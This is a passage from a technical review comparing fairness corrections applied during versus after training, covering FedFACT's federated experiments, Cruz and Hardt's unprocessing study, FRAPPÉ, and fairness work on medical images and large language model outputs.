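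Choosing the answer with the higher expected reward means flagging men whose probability of illness is at least 0.55 and women whose probability is at least 0.45. LoGoFair's formula gives the same thresholds for these multipliers. Both versions of FedFACT are designed to produce the decisions that such a table implies, but they use different methods and different information about the patient.

### During training: rewards that change every round

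The training-time version turns the rewards into a loss. It first adds a constant to every entry of the table to make all the rewards positive. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the resulting rewards for answering "healthy" and "ill", and $h$ is the model's score, the loss for one patient is

$$\ell = -\,r_0 \ln(1-h)\; -\; r_1 \ln h$$

With a constant of 0.2, an ill man has $r_0 = 0.2$ and $r_1 = 1.1$, while an ill woman has 0.2 and 1.3. Missing the woman therefore increases the loss more, an approach called cost-sensitive learning. Zhang, Han and colleagues prove that a model that exactly minimises this loss makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the current multipliers.

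Each client trains a shared model and a local model that never leaves the client. The client makes decisions using a weighted average of the two models' scores.

1. The server sends out the shared model and the current $\lambda$.
2. Each client applies its combined model to its own records, counts the decisions for each group and outcome, and compares the gaps with the limits.
3. The client updates $\mu_k$ and works out its contribution to the next $\lambda$. It also gives more weight to whichever of its two models has the lower loss.
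4. It trains both models with the new rewards.
5. It sends back the change in the shared model and its contribution to $\lambda$. The server averages the model changes by client size and updates $\lambda$.

FedFACT changes the multiplier in proportion to how far the gap exceeds the limit, so a gap of 0.18 has a much larger effect than a gap of 0.02. FedFB takes the same size step for both. FedFACT also measures gaps from actual decisions, so it detects them even when the smooth surrogate loss is misleading. That loss affects only how well the models respond to the new rewards.

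The convergence proof covers a classifier that averages the models from all $T$ rounds, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But in the experiments, Zhang, Han and colleagues used only the last round's model. Averaging up to ten recent models changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points and brought no consistent benefit.

### After training: multipliers fitted to fixed scores

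The post-training version leaves the federated model unchanged and fits only the multipliers. Suppose the finished model gives a man a score of 0.52. With the rewards in the table, "ill" has an average reward of 0.52 × 0.9 − 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.42 and "healthy" has 0.48, so the corrected classifier doesn't flag him. For a woman with the same score, "ill" has an average reward of 0.62, and the classifier flags her.

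The clients and the server search for the multipliers much as in LoGoFair. Here, though, each client updates only $\mu_k$ and sends the server the slope of its part of the objective with respect to $\lambda$, which the server uses to update $\lambda$.

This step doesn't require labels showing who is really ill. The client uses each person's group and score, and the score stands in for the outcome. A hospital with many recent X-rays and no confirmed diagnoses can therefore use it, although the original training still needed labels. Equal opportunity requires some information about labels, because the rewards then depend on how many ill patients each group has, and someone must count or estimate them. The estimates of true positive rates can also be wrong if the scores are wrong, a weakness shared with LoGoFair.

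During training, the clients and the server exchange the whole shared model plus the multipliers. The version applied after training needs far less communication, because they exchange only the values for $\lambda$, two for every combination of class and group. That makes eight numbers for a yes-or-no decision with two groups, and 40 for five classes and four groups. As in LoGoFair, secure aggregation could hide each client's contribution.

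### Results on four datasets

Zhang, Han and colleagues tested both versions on COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and ENEM. COMPAS had two clients and the others had five. They trained logistic regressions on COMPAS and Adult, a small neural network on 100,000 ENEM records, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CelebA. They used 40% of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five runs. The sensitive attribute was race on COMPAS and ENEM and sex on Adult. For CelebA, the paper gives race in one place and gender in another.

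The FedFACT experiments divided the records among clients in two ways. One was the usual Dirichlet split by sensitive attribute, with a parameter of 0.5. The other, which the paper calls the heterogeneous split, varies the link between group and outcome across clients. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of ill men, healthy men, ill women and healthy women. One client might receive 80% of the ill men and healthy women and 20% of the healthy men and ill women, and a second client the rest. Then 80% of the men and 20% of the women at the first client are ill, and the reverse is true at the second. A perfectly accurate model would have a demographic parity gap of 0.60 at each client and none overall, so this split tests the conflict between local and global limits much better than the Dirichlet split does.

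These are the demographic parity results with both limits applied. Each pair lists the value for correction during training first, then the value for correction after training.

| Dataset and split | Accuracy | Global gap | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Dirichlet | 61.17%, 67.33% | 0.0407, 0.0139 | 0.0732, 0.0641 |
| Adult, Dirichlet | 82.04%, 82.74% | 0.0014, 0.0134 | 0.0401, 0.0274 |
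| CelebA, Dirichlet | 86.15%, 87.06% | 0.0382, 0.0093 | 0.0473, 0.0172 |
| ENEM, Dirichlet | 68.33%, 71.21% | 0.0493, 0.0056 | 0.0487, 0.0198 |
| COMPAS, heterogeneous | 61.44%, 64.41% | 0.0676, 0.0408 | 0.0789, 0.0680 |
| Adult, heterogeneous | 81.19%, 81.31% | 0.0055, 0.0053 | 0.0239, 0.0293 |
| CelebA, heterogeneous | 86.38%, 87.75% | 0.0355, 0.0088 | 0.0634, 0.0247 |
| ENEM, heterogeneous | 65.57%, 70.91% | 0.0037, 0.0068 | 0.0177, 0.0212 |

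Correction after training was more accurate than correction during training in all eight rows, and usually fairer. On COMPAS with the Dirichlet split, correction after training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points relative to FedAvg, while correction during training lowered it by 8.6. On ENEM, the losses were 1.3 and 4.2 points, respectively.

Adult is the main exception. With the Dirichlet split, correction during training reduced the global gap to 0.0014, compared with 0.0134 for correction afterwards, and lost only 0.7 points more accuracy. On about 18,000 test records, a perfectly fair model would typically show a gap of about 0.005 by chance, so 0.0014 is effectively zero. With the heterogeneous split of Adult, the two versions were practically tied. On ENEM with the heterogeneous split, correction during training left slightly smaller gaps but was 5.3 points less accurate.

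Zhang, Han and colleagues say they set both limits to 0.01 in this table, but its Dirichlet figures for COMPAS and Adult are identical to those they list elsewhere for limits of zero. They also give no standard deviations. A single run on COMPAS has only about 2,500 test records, so its accuracy has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The six-point difference on COMPAS is too large to be noise, but the 0.12-point difference on Adult could easily be noise.

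### FairFed, FedFB and FCFL on the same data

The same experiments include several earlier methods. One of them, praFFL, trains a personalised model for each client according to how that client weighs accuracy against fairness. "Linear program" is Duan and colleagues' 2025 method, which changes finished decisions at random. Each cell gives accuracy, the global gap and the largest local gap for the Dirichlet split.

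| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.7%, 0.277, 0.359 | 84.5%, 0.177, 0.231 | 89.1%, 0.144, 0.131 | 72.5%, 0.216, 0.219 |
| FairFed | 59.4%, 0.101, 0.102 | 80.7%, 0.098, 0.143 | 81.9%, 0.070, 0.106 | 64.9%, 0.098, 0.173 |
| FedFB | 58.1%, 0.088, 0.098 | 81.9%, 0.075, 0.117 | 85.3%, 0.119, 0.095 | 68.9%, 0.082, 0.165 |
| FCFL | 56.5%, 0.065, 0.061 | 81.9%, 0.085, 0.146 | 83.8%, 0.070, 0.109 | 66.2%, 0.075, 0.089 |
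| praFFL | 59.9%, 0.082, 0.097 | 81.0%, 0.059, 0.076 | 85.5%, 0.073, 0.086 | 66.4%, 0.075, 0.082 |
| Linear program | 64.5%, 0.059, 0.094 | 81.1%, 0.026, 0.059 | 85.6%, 0.031, 0.058 | 69.0%, 0.047, 0.069 |

The post-training version of FedFACT beats all of these fairness methods on every measure, except that FCFL has a slightly smaller local gap on COMPAS. However, FCFL's accuracy there is only 56.5%, about the same as predicting that no one reoffends, since a little over half of the people in the data did not.

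FedFB's gap of 0.075 on Adult is probably due more to the split or the chosen settings than to the method, since Zeng and colleagues reached 0.002 at a similar accuracy.

FCFL's row for Adult is also puzzling because its local gap is larger than its global gap, even though FCFL limits local gaps. The LoGoFair paper reports nearly the same two numbers with local and global reversed, so one of the papers may have swapped them.

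Zhang, Han and colleagues tuned the baselines over a range of settings and set their fairness parameters strictly for the main comparison. In an appendix they also vary each method's fairness setting and plot accuracy against the global gap, which is a fairer way to compare methods. FedFACT has the best curves for both demographic parity and equalised odds. (Their equalised odds measure averages the differences in true and false positive rates instead of taking the larger one.)

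### One version knows the patient's group

The comparison in FedFACT doesn't show that correction after training is better in itself, because the two classifiers use different information. The training-time classifier is attribute-blind, meaning that each patient's group is used to compute the loss but the finished model makes predictions without it. The post-training classifier is attribute-aware, so it can directly give men and women different thresholds.

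A blind classifier can only adjust its threshold according to how likely a patient is to belong to each group. If $q(x)$ is the probability that a patient with X-ray $x$ is a man, the best blind rule for the global limit flags the patient when

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{men}}} - \frac{1-q(x)}{p_{\text{women}}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$ and equal groups, the threshold is 0.54 for an X-ray that is 90% likely to be a man's. If the X-ray gives no information about sex, the threshold stays at 0.50. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of rule to several sensitive attributes at once. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives a similar adjustment for equal opportunity, and the size of the adjustment depends on how confidently the features predict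 the group.

The difference can be very large. Consider a hospital with 100 men and 100 women:

| Probability of illness | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 60 |

Without a correction, the model flags 60 men and 40 women and is right for 84% of patients on average. An attribute-aware classifier closes the demographic parity gap by no longer flagging the 20 men whose probability of illness is 0.6, and accuracy falls to 82%. If the X-ray shows the probability of illness but gives no other clue to the patient's sex, removing the flags at 0.6 would affect equal numbers of men and women and leave the gap unchanged. The best blind classifier with no gap must stop flagging the 60 sickest patients, and accuracy falls to 60%.

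Real data usually contain more clues to a person's sex or race, and the size of FedFACT's differences fits this explanation. Correction after training had the smallest advantages with the Dirichlet split on Adult, where features such as being a husband or wife reveal a person's sex, and on CelebA, where the model's input is a photo of the person's face. It had the largest advantage on COMPAS, whose few features reveal less about race. The linear program's results also fit this explanation. Its correction is cruder than FedFACT's but attribute-aware, and it was more accurate than the training-time version of FedFACT on COMPAS and ENEM.

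On pooled data, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) applies the same post-training correction to models with and without access to the sensitive attribute. The models with access were generally more accurate and had larger fairness gaps before correction, but in most cases they were fairer than the models without access afterward. Since both were corrected after training, access to the attribute matters independently of timing.

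FedFACT therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from correcting later. The two versions also differ in structure, since the training-time classifier combines a shared model with a local one. A cleaner test would give both versions the sensitive attribute or withhold it from both. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two attribute-blind methods, but on pooled data. FedFACT's comparison is still relevant to a federation that may legally use the attribute, because being able to use it is one of the practical advantages of a later correction.

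### Changing the limits

Zhang, Han and colleagues varied the global and local limits between 0 and 0.04 on COMPAS and Adult. The next table shows the strictest and loosest settings, again as accuracy, global gap and largest local gap.

| Dataset, split and timing | Both limits 0 | Both limits 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Dirichlet, during | 61.17%, 0.041, 0.073 | 62.39%, 0.072, 0.111 |
| COMPAS, Dirichlet, after | 67.33%, 0.014, 0.064 | 68.03%, 0.065, 0.060 |
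| Adult, Dirichlet, during | 82.04%, 0.001, 0.040 | 82.66%, 0.022, 0.045 |
| Adult, Dirichlet, after | 82.74%, 0.013, 0.027 | 82.81%, 0.019, 0.028 |
| COMPAS, heterogeneous, during | 60.22%, 0.040, 0.075 | 62.39%, 0.088, 0.097 |
| COMPAS, heterogeneous, after | 64.56%, 0.008, 0.008 | 65.82%, 0.051, 0.057 |
| Adult, heterogeneous, during | 80.99%, 0.002, 0.041 | 82.14%, 0.049, 0.050 |
| Adult, heterogeneous, after | 81.25%, 0.014, 0.028 | 82.63%, 0.035, 0.052 |

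Looser limits generally bring larger fairness gaps and higher accuracy, as expected. But on new records the gaps often exceed the limits, especially on COMPAS, where a limit of 0.04 left gaps of up to 0.11. Zhang, Han and colleagues attribute this to small samples. Their error bounds depend on the size of the smallest group at any client, and they acknowledge that local fairness needs many records at each client, whereas global fairness needs only enough records in total.

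On Adult with the Dirichlet split, correction after training has the opposite problem, giving up accuracy to make the gap smaller than required. Loosening both limits to 0.04 hardly changed the results, and accuracy stayed 1.7 points below FedAvg's. The best classifier for that limit would use most of the permitted gap to recover accuracy, but this one's gap was only 0.019. The search for the multipliers may not have reached the best values.

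The limits work better with the heterogeneous split, which also shows how much local fairness reduces accuracy. With the global limit at zero, tightening the local limit from 0.04 to zero lowered the post-training version's accuracy on Adult from 82.46% to 81.25%. Tightening the global limit to zero, with the local limit already at zero, lowered it only from 81.62% to 81.25%.

For the post-training version on COMPAS with the heterogeneous split, the largest local gap is 0.068 in the main comparison but 0.0075 here, which is hard to reconcile because the limits are almost the same. With about 1,200 test records per client, chance alone would normally produce a gap larger than 0.0075. The COMPAS figures are therefore weak evidence of how precisely either version controls local fairness.

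### When there are more than two classes

Correction after training lost its clear advantage when there were more than two classes. Zhang, Han and colleagues tested this by combining two CelebA labels, smiling and having a big nose, into four classes, and by dividing ENEM's humanities scores into five. They compared four racial groups on ENEM, and again used five clients. They report the results only as curves. Correction after training did not enforce the local limits precisely, particularly for equal opportunity, and correction during training controlled fairness better.

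FedFACT attributes this result to the small number of local records. With five classes and four groups, a client has to estimate 20 different rates for equal opportunity, and some clients would have had fewer than ten people in certain groups if the experiment had included every racial category. It argues that the training-time version benefits from data across the whole network. This is plausible for the shared model, but in both versions each client still measures its local gaps on the same few records. An experiment that varied only the number of records per client would show whether sample size is the cause.

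### Rounds and numbers of clients

The post-training version converged in fewer than ten rounds on all four datasets, while the training-time version took fewer than 40. The post-training count excludes the rounds FedAvg needs to train the model first. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe the training-time version as comparable to FedAvg in speed, so a network without a trained model saves little communication by applying the correction after training.

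If a trained model already exists, correcting it requires each client to upload far less data than training a new one with fairness limits. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, or 45 MB at four bytes each, so each client would upload about 1.8 GB over 40 rounds of training. For the post-training correction, each client would upload eight numbers in each of ten rounds, a total of 320 bytes. The training-time version also has each client train two models, which should roughly double the local computation compared with FedAvg, though the paper gives no running times.

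Another experiment varied the number of clients from 2 to 50, with the Dirichlet parameter set to 5 so that each client would have enough records from each group. Fairness gaps tended to grow with the number of clients. The training-time version sometimes lost a little accuracy. The post-training version's gaps fluctuated widely on COMPAS, which is unsurprising because each client has an average of only 74 training records when there are 50 clients.

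### Debiased representations and combined corrections

Zhang, Han and colleagues call the two versions complementary because they think only training can remove bias from a model's internal representations. Trivedi and colleagues make the same objection to post-training methods, which they say address "only prediction-time fairness, not a shared biased representation".

The objection matters most when clients reuse a model's internal layers for other tasks, because corrected thresholds don't carry over to them. For a single decision, it matters only if the scores are inaccurate, because adjusting accurate scores already gives the best fair classifier.

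The experiments don't test the claim about representations. The models for COMPAS and Adult were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so no learned representations to debias. The models for CelebA and ENEM had hidden layers, but Zhang, Han and colleagues didn't check whether training with fairness limits had changed the representations, for instance by testing how well the hidden layers predict a person's group. The training-time loss changes how the model's outputs are scored, so it affects the hidden layers only indirectly, as training adjusts them to fit the new scoring.

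FedFACT also suggests using both corrections together for federations with limited resources and varied clients, but none of its experiments combines the two. Running one after the other could cause a problem because the training-time loss changes what the scores mean. With the rewards and the constant of 0.2 from the earlier example, a fully trained model that can tell men from women would give a man whose true probability of illness is 0.9 a score of 0.77, and a woman with the same probability a score of 0.80. A later correction that treated these scores as probabilities would misjudge how many errors each change adds, so the clients would probably have to recalibrate the scores first.

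Zhang, Li and colleagues also developed their two attribute-blind methods separately. They prove that, with enough data, each approaches the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness. If one method reaches that balance, adding the other can't improve it, so combining them could help only where both fall short, for instance because data are limited.

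## Tests on pooled data: when a later correction matches constrained training

Comparisons of federated methods cover only a handful of datasets, and the methods often start from different models and end at different levels of fairness. Researchers with pooled data can train thousands of models and control for both differences. They have proved that a later correction can fail completely, but in an experiment with 11,000 models it never did worse than constrained training.

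### A problem that defeats later correction

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a problem with one feature $X$, a group $A$ and an outcome $Y$, each equal to 0 or 1. Half of the people have $Y=1$, and for a small number $\epsilon$

$$\Pr(A=y \mid Y=y) = 1-\epsilon, \qquad \Pr(X=y \mid Y=y) = 1-2\epsilon$$

Both $A$ and $X$ predict the outcome well, but $A$ does so slightly better. Among people with the same outcome, the two are unrelated. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.1$, that $A=1$ means the patient is a man, and that $X=1$ means a certain sign is visible on the X-ray. A hospital with 1,000 patients would then have these numbers:

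| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the sign | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Men without the sign | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Women with the sign | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| Women without the sign | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The most accurate yes-or-no model flags every man and no woman. It is right for 900 patients, but its equalised odds gap is 1, the largest possible. A correction that uses only these decisions and the patient's sex must treat all men alike and all women alike. To equalise the rates, it has to flag all patients at random with the same probability, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A model that flags everyone with the sign also equalises the rates, but it is right for 800 patients, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both sexes.

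Post-FFL and random flipping would both fail here because they start from finished decisions. A correction that uses the probabilities in the table would work, because thresholds of 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women flag exactly the patients with the sign. Woodworth and colleagues point out that correcting the best possible predictor works if training used the squared error or another strictly convex loss. It can fail if training used only the number of mistakes, or the hinge loss of support vector machines, because the best predictor may then indicate only which answer is more likely.

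Their other example shows that the scores aren't always enough for a later correction to match constrained training. Here training minimises the squared error, but only within a restricted class of models, such as linear models that use a single feature. The model that uses sex has a squared error of 0.09 and the one that uses the sign has 0.16, so training produces the first, which gives every man a score of 0.9 and every woman 0.1. These scores contain no information about the sign, so the best fair correction is a constant, with an error of 0.25. Training under a fairness constraint would have produced the model that uses the sign, with its error of 0.16. A cap on the total size of the model's weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, can have the same effect as restricting the class of models.

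The restriction matters more than the model being linear, because an ordinary logistic regression on both features would reproduce all four probabilities in the table exactly, and a later correction would then lose nothing. The example also depends on the group being better evidence than anything else the model uses, which seems unlikely for a chest X-ray.

A hospital can check how far it is from this extreme by measuring its model's gap. Woodworth and colleagues prove that correcting a yes-or-no model to exact equalised odds raises its error rate by at most its original gap. If the gap is 0.05, the correction raises the error rate by at most five percentage points. In the counterexample the gap was 1, so the bound did not limit the increase.

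They concluded that training has to take fairness into account, but they kept the later correction. Their procedure uses half of the data to train a model with an approximate fairness limit and the other half to correct it. The correction helps because a model trained under a limit may show a larger gap on new people when the class of models is more complex. The correction sets only four probabilities, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

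The training step of this procedure is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. In the worst case, it is hard even to find a fair classifier that does nearly as well as the best fair linear one. Practical training methods may therefore fail to find the fair model that in theory beats a later correction. Woodworth and colleagues also report that a later correction matches constrained training for linear models with squared error, if the fairness condition is weakened to restrict only correlations.

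Combining constrained training with a later correction has brought little improvement. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models with a fairness method on ENEM and on census income data until the fairness gap fell below a set value, then applied a correction. The results improved slightly in some cases but usually fell between those of the two methods used alone.

### How an unequal comparison favours the weaker method

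Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two common errors had made later correction look worse than it is. (Moritz Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper that introduced the correction, so he was defending his own method, but the code and the results for every model are public.)

One error is to compare methods built on different base models. Suppose a team adds a fairness constraint to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and reaches 81% accuracy with a fairness gap of 0.05. It then trains a logistic regression, corrects it after training to the same gap, and gets 78%. The three-point difference may come entirely from the trees, which often beat logistic regression on tabular data even without a fairness constraint.

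The other error is comparing methods at different fairness levels. Training-time methods usually leave some gap, while researchers usually set the later correction to remove it entirely, partly because popular software offered no other option. On Adult, tightening the limits from 0.02 to zero lowered LoGoFair's accuracy by three points. A method that stops at 0.02 can therefore look three points more accurate than one that reaches zero, even if the two would perform equally well at the same fairness level.

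Tuning adds to the problem. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh and Cheng, 2024) found that most fairness methods perform comparably once each is tuned, so the choice of test conditions can make one method look best. FedFB's much larger gaps on Adult in other teams' experiments suggest that the federated literature has the same weakness.

Cruz and Hardt deal with the fairness level by allowing a gap of size $r$ in the correction. For a model $f$ that gives scores, the corrected version is

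$$\pi_r(f) = \text{the most accurate classifier from group-specific thresholds on } f \text{ with an equalised odds gap of at most } r$$

With $r=0$, the group for which the model works worst limits performance on the others, as in the example of random flipping. A small positive $r$ lets each group stay closer to its own best point. In one illustration, $r = 0.05$ removes the need for random decisions. A linear program finds the solution.

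Unprocessing deals with the base models. It is the same search with no limit on the gap, $\pi_\infty(f)$, and it turns a fairness-trained model back into an unconstrained one. Take these invented results:

| Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained without a fairness constraint | 82% | 0.20 |
| B, trained with a fairness constraint | 80% | 0.05 |
| B after unprocessing | 81% | 0.19 |

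A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is clearly better. But the unprocessed version of B can be compared with A directly, and it is less accurate than A. This suggests that A has the better scores, and that correcting A to a gap of 0.05 would give at least 80% accuracy.

This inference is unproven, and it fails in the hospital example. Suppose one model uses only sex and another uses only the sign. Unprocessing turns both into the same rule, which flags all men and no women and is 90% accurate. But after correction, the first model can be at most 50% accurate and the second at most 80%. Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether anything like this happens with real data.

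### Eleven thousand models

The tests used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. The sensitive attribute was race, and each task was run once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. A smaller survey of medical spending, with about 49,000 people, brought the total to eleven test scenarios.

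Each scenario involved 1,000 trained models, 50 for each of 20 methods. Four methods were ordinary learners: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with two ways of altering the data before training and three ways of constraining the training. Each model had randomly chosen settings, so there were many chances to find good settings for the fairness methods.

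Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, regardless of fairness. They corrected this model to gaps from zero up to its own, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on test data. In all eleven scenarios, the corrected versions were at least as accurate as every other model at the same gap, within the 95% confidence intervals.

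Fairness methods can still be useful. The winning scores came from plain gradient boosting on the income and insurance tasks. On commuting time and employment, they came from gradient boosting on data from which a pre-processing method had removed correlations with race. On changes of address, they came from a model trained under a fairness constraint. The fairness methods may have helped by producing better scores, perhaps because some of them use far more computing time. For the final step, the experiment supports taking the most accurate scores available, whichever method produced them, and setting the fairness level with thresholds.

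Access to the sensitive attribute may explain part of the result, because models trained under a constraint generally don't use a person's race when they make a decision. The same may be true of *FedFACT*'s matched comparison.

Cruz and Hardt left out two datasets that appear in the federated experiments, COMPAS because of errors in how it was collected, and German credit because it is small, old and badly encoded. With only two racial groups, four of the five census tasks had gaps below 0.1 before any correction, and two had gaps below 0.01, so there was little for any method to improve. The medical spending survey gave the most uncertain results, and Cruz and Hardt suspect that scores from smaller datasets are further from the true probabilities.

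*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports similar results under harder conditions, testing fairness methods on synthetic tables whose generators add noise to protect the people in the original data. Later correction gave a better balance than pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, and it also did better than training-time methods. The ranking held when the correction also had to use privacy-protected data.

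In Cruz and Hardt's experiments on tabular data, optimising accuracy and fairness together during training brought no measurable advantage. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, still maintains the older and reasonable view that training-time methods typically achieve the best balance because they optimise both together.

### FRAPPÉ: a training penalty as a later correction

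Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, developed a later correction that doesn't need the sensitive attribute at decision time. It leaves the trained model $f_{\text{base}}$ unchanged and adds the output of a small second model $T$:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

$T$ uses the same kind of features as the original model. It learns by minimising

$$\text{average distance between } f_{\text{fair}}(x) \text{ and } f_{\text{base}}(x) \;+\; \lambda \times \text{fairness penalty}$$

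The penalty can be any that a training-time method uses, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Computing the penalty requires some records with group labels, while the distance can be computed without group labels or outcomes.

Linear regression shows why this can equal training with the penalty from the start. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the weights with the smallest squared error on $n$ records. For any other weights $\theta$,

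$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-\theta_{\text{base}}^\top x_i)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\theta_{\text{base}}^\top x_i-y_i)^2$$

The cross term in the expanded square is zero because the errors of the least-squares solution are uncorrelated with every feature. The last sum doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the prediction error plus a penalty is the same as minimising the distance from the base model plus that penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove the equivalence for a wider family of models that includes logistic regression, using a different measure of distance.

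For neural networks, they have experiments but no proof. They converted several training-time methods into later corrections and tested them on Adult, COMPAS, ENEM, a survey of high-school students and, for a continuous sensitive attribute, data on crime in US communities. The corrections achieved about the same balance between error and fairness as the original methods, although $T$ was only a linear model and the base network had three layers. On Adult, tracing the full trade-off for one penalty took 11.7 minutes, including training the base model, versus 85.4 minutes for the training-time version.

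However, $T$ learns to recognise group membership indirectly. On Adult, its output correlated with marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex. These features also help predict income, which may be why the method matched or outperformed an earlier correction that applies a separate adjustment to each group.

FRAPPÉ had its clearest advantage when few records included the sensitive attribute. The training-time method then overfitted its fairness penalty to those records. Stopping training early prevented this but left the model undertrained for prediction. At worst, the training-time method did little better than giving the favourable answer to people at random. FRAPPÉ can train the base model on all records and needs the few that include the sensitive attribute only for the correction. This would suit a hospital that records race for only some of its patients.

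*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar adjuster that matched training-time methods almost exactly, and gives theoretical bounds on the difference. For models that predict a number instead of a class, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correcting a sufficiently good ordinary regression is minimax optimal, so no method does substantially better in the worst case. Like Cruz and Hardt's paper, it suggests improving the ordinary model first.

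### Images, text and large pretrained models

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. The best recent evidence for chest X-rays is indirect. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) asked whether models rank patients less well in some groups or only use an unsuitable threshold for those groups. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random patient with a finding scores higher than a random patient without it. Changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking, but if two groups have the same ROC curve, separate thresholds can equalise both error rates without random decisions.

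They tested 117 chest X-ray models, each combining one of nine public image encoders with a logistic regression. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant difference in ranking between racial groups. But false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Another 299 models, most using encoders the team had pretrained in different ways, showed the same pattern.

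This supports trying thresholds before retraining, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any correction. Differences that were not statistically significant may still be real, especially in the smaller groups. The test data included only 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, all at one hospital. Two curves can also have the same area under them but different shapes.

Direct tests on images are less encouraging. For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) spent more than 10,000 GPU hours tuning fairness methods and an ordinary model on seven image datasets. Most of the methods didn't reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model. The benchmark includes one later correction, OxonFair. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (*OxonFair*, 2024) designed it to withstand overfitting by enforcing fairness on validation data. These are the results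 on five datasets about people. The first number is accuracy, or the area under the ROC curve for the two skin datasets, and the second is an equalised odds score, where 100 means no gap.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary model | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex | 86.6, 81.9 | 86.5, 78.1 |
| UTKFace, race | 92.8, 97.6 | 92.4, 96.4 |
| Facet, sex | 67.6, 96.5 | 68.1, 83.4 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions, age | 88.4, 86.8 | 88.5, 99.3 |
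| Fitzpatrick skin disease, skin type | 89.7, 94.9 | 89.6, 99.3 |

OxonFair nearly removed the gap on both medical datasets and widened it on the other three. But Tan and colleagues selected each method's settings for equal accuracy between groups, not for equalised odds, so OxonFair may still be able to meet an equalised odds target despite the lower scores. The high medical scores may also be misleading. Only about 14% of the skin images are malignant, and a model that flags almost nobody would also score close to 100. The area under the ROC curve wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

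Randomly altering the training images gave the most dependable improvement. Tan and colleagues classified it as raising performance for both groups on all seven datasets. But the accuracy gap between the groups widened slightly on five of them, so even with a better base model, the gap still needs correcting.

Users of a commercial large language model often can't retrain it or see its internal layers. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used only the probabilities such a model gives for its answers. They prompted the model to predict both the outcome and the person's group, recalibrated these predictions on labelled examples, and trained a small fair classifier on the results. The final decision doesn't use the person's recorded group. In tests with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets of tables and text, the method balanced accuracy and fairness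 well.

Which approach worked better depended on the amount of data. On the Adult dataset, the model's answers amount to four numbers per person, whereas the internal representation of the smallest open model has 4,096. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers worked better. With more data, their results levelled off and fair classifiers trained on the original table overtook them, as did those trained on the internal representation when there was the most data. This is a milder form of the restricted-class problem, because the outputs had lost information that a fair classifier could have used. Xian and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that outputs alone are sufficient only if the model's probabilities are the best possible, which is unlikely in practice.

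### What changes when the data are federated

The pooled experiments fit and test the correction on people from the same source. Hospitals in a network have different patients, and the gap between groups can differ in size too. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, among models with a significant difference in false positive rates between racial groups, the median difference was 12 percentage points at one hospital and 6 at the other. Thresholds that suit the first hospital could overcorrect at the second. Separate thresholds for each hospital avoid this but need local data.

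FRAPPÉ's equivalence also depends on the data coming from a single population, and Ţifrea and colleagues leave differences between datasets for future work. The cross term in the derivation is zero over all the training records, but usually not over one client's share of them. A client that fits $T$ alone therefore won't generally get the model that penalised training on its own data would produce. The clients could instead train $T$ together, and the messages would be small because $T$ is a linear model with one weight per feature.

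Sample sizes differ even more. Cruz and Hardt set aside 20% of each census dataset, at least 120,000 people, to fit the correction. One client in Zhou and Goel's split of Adult had only 41 high-earning women. Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of records inversely proportional to the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome.

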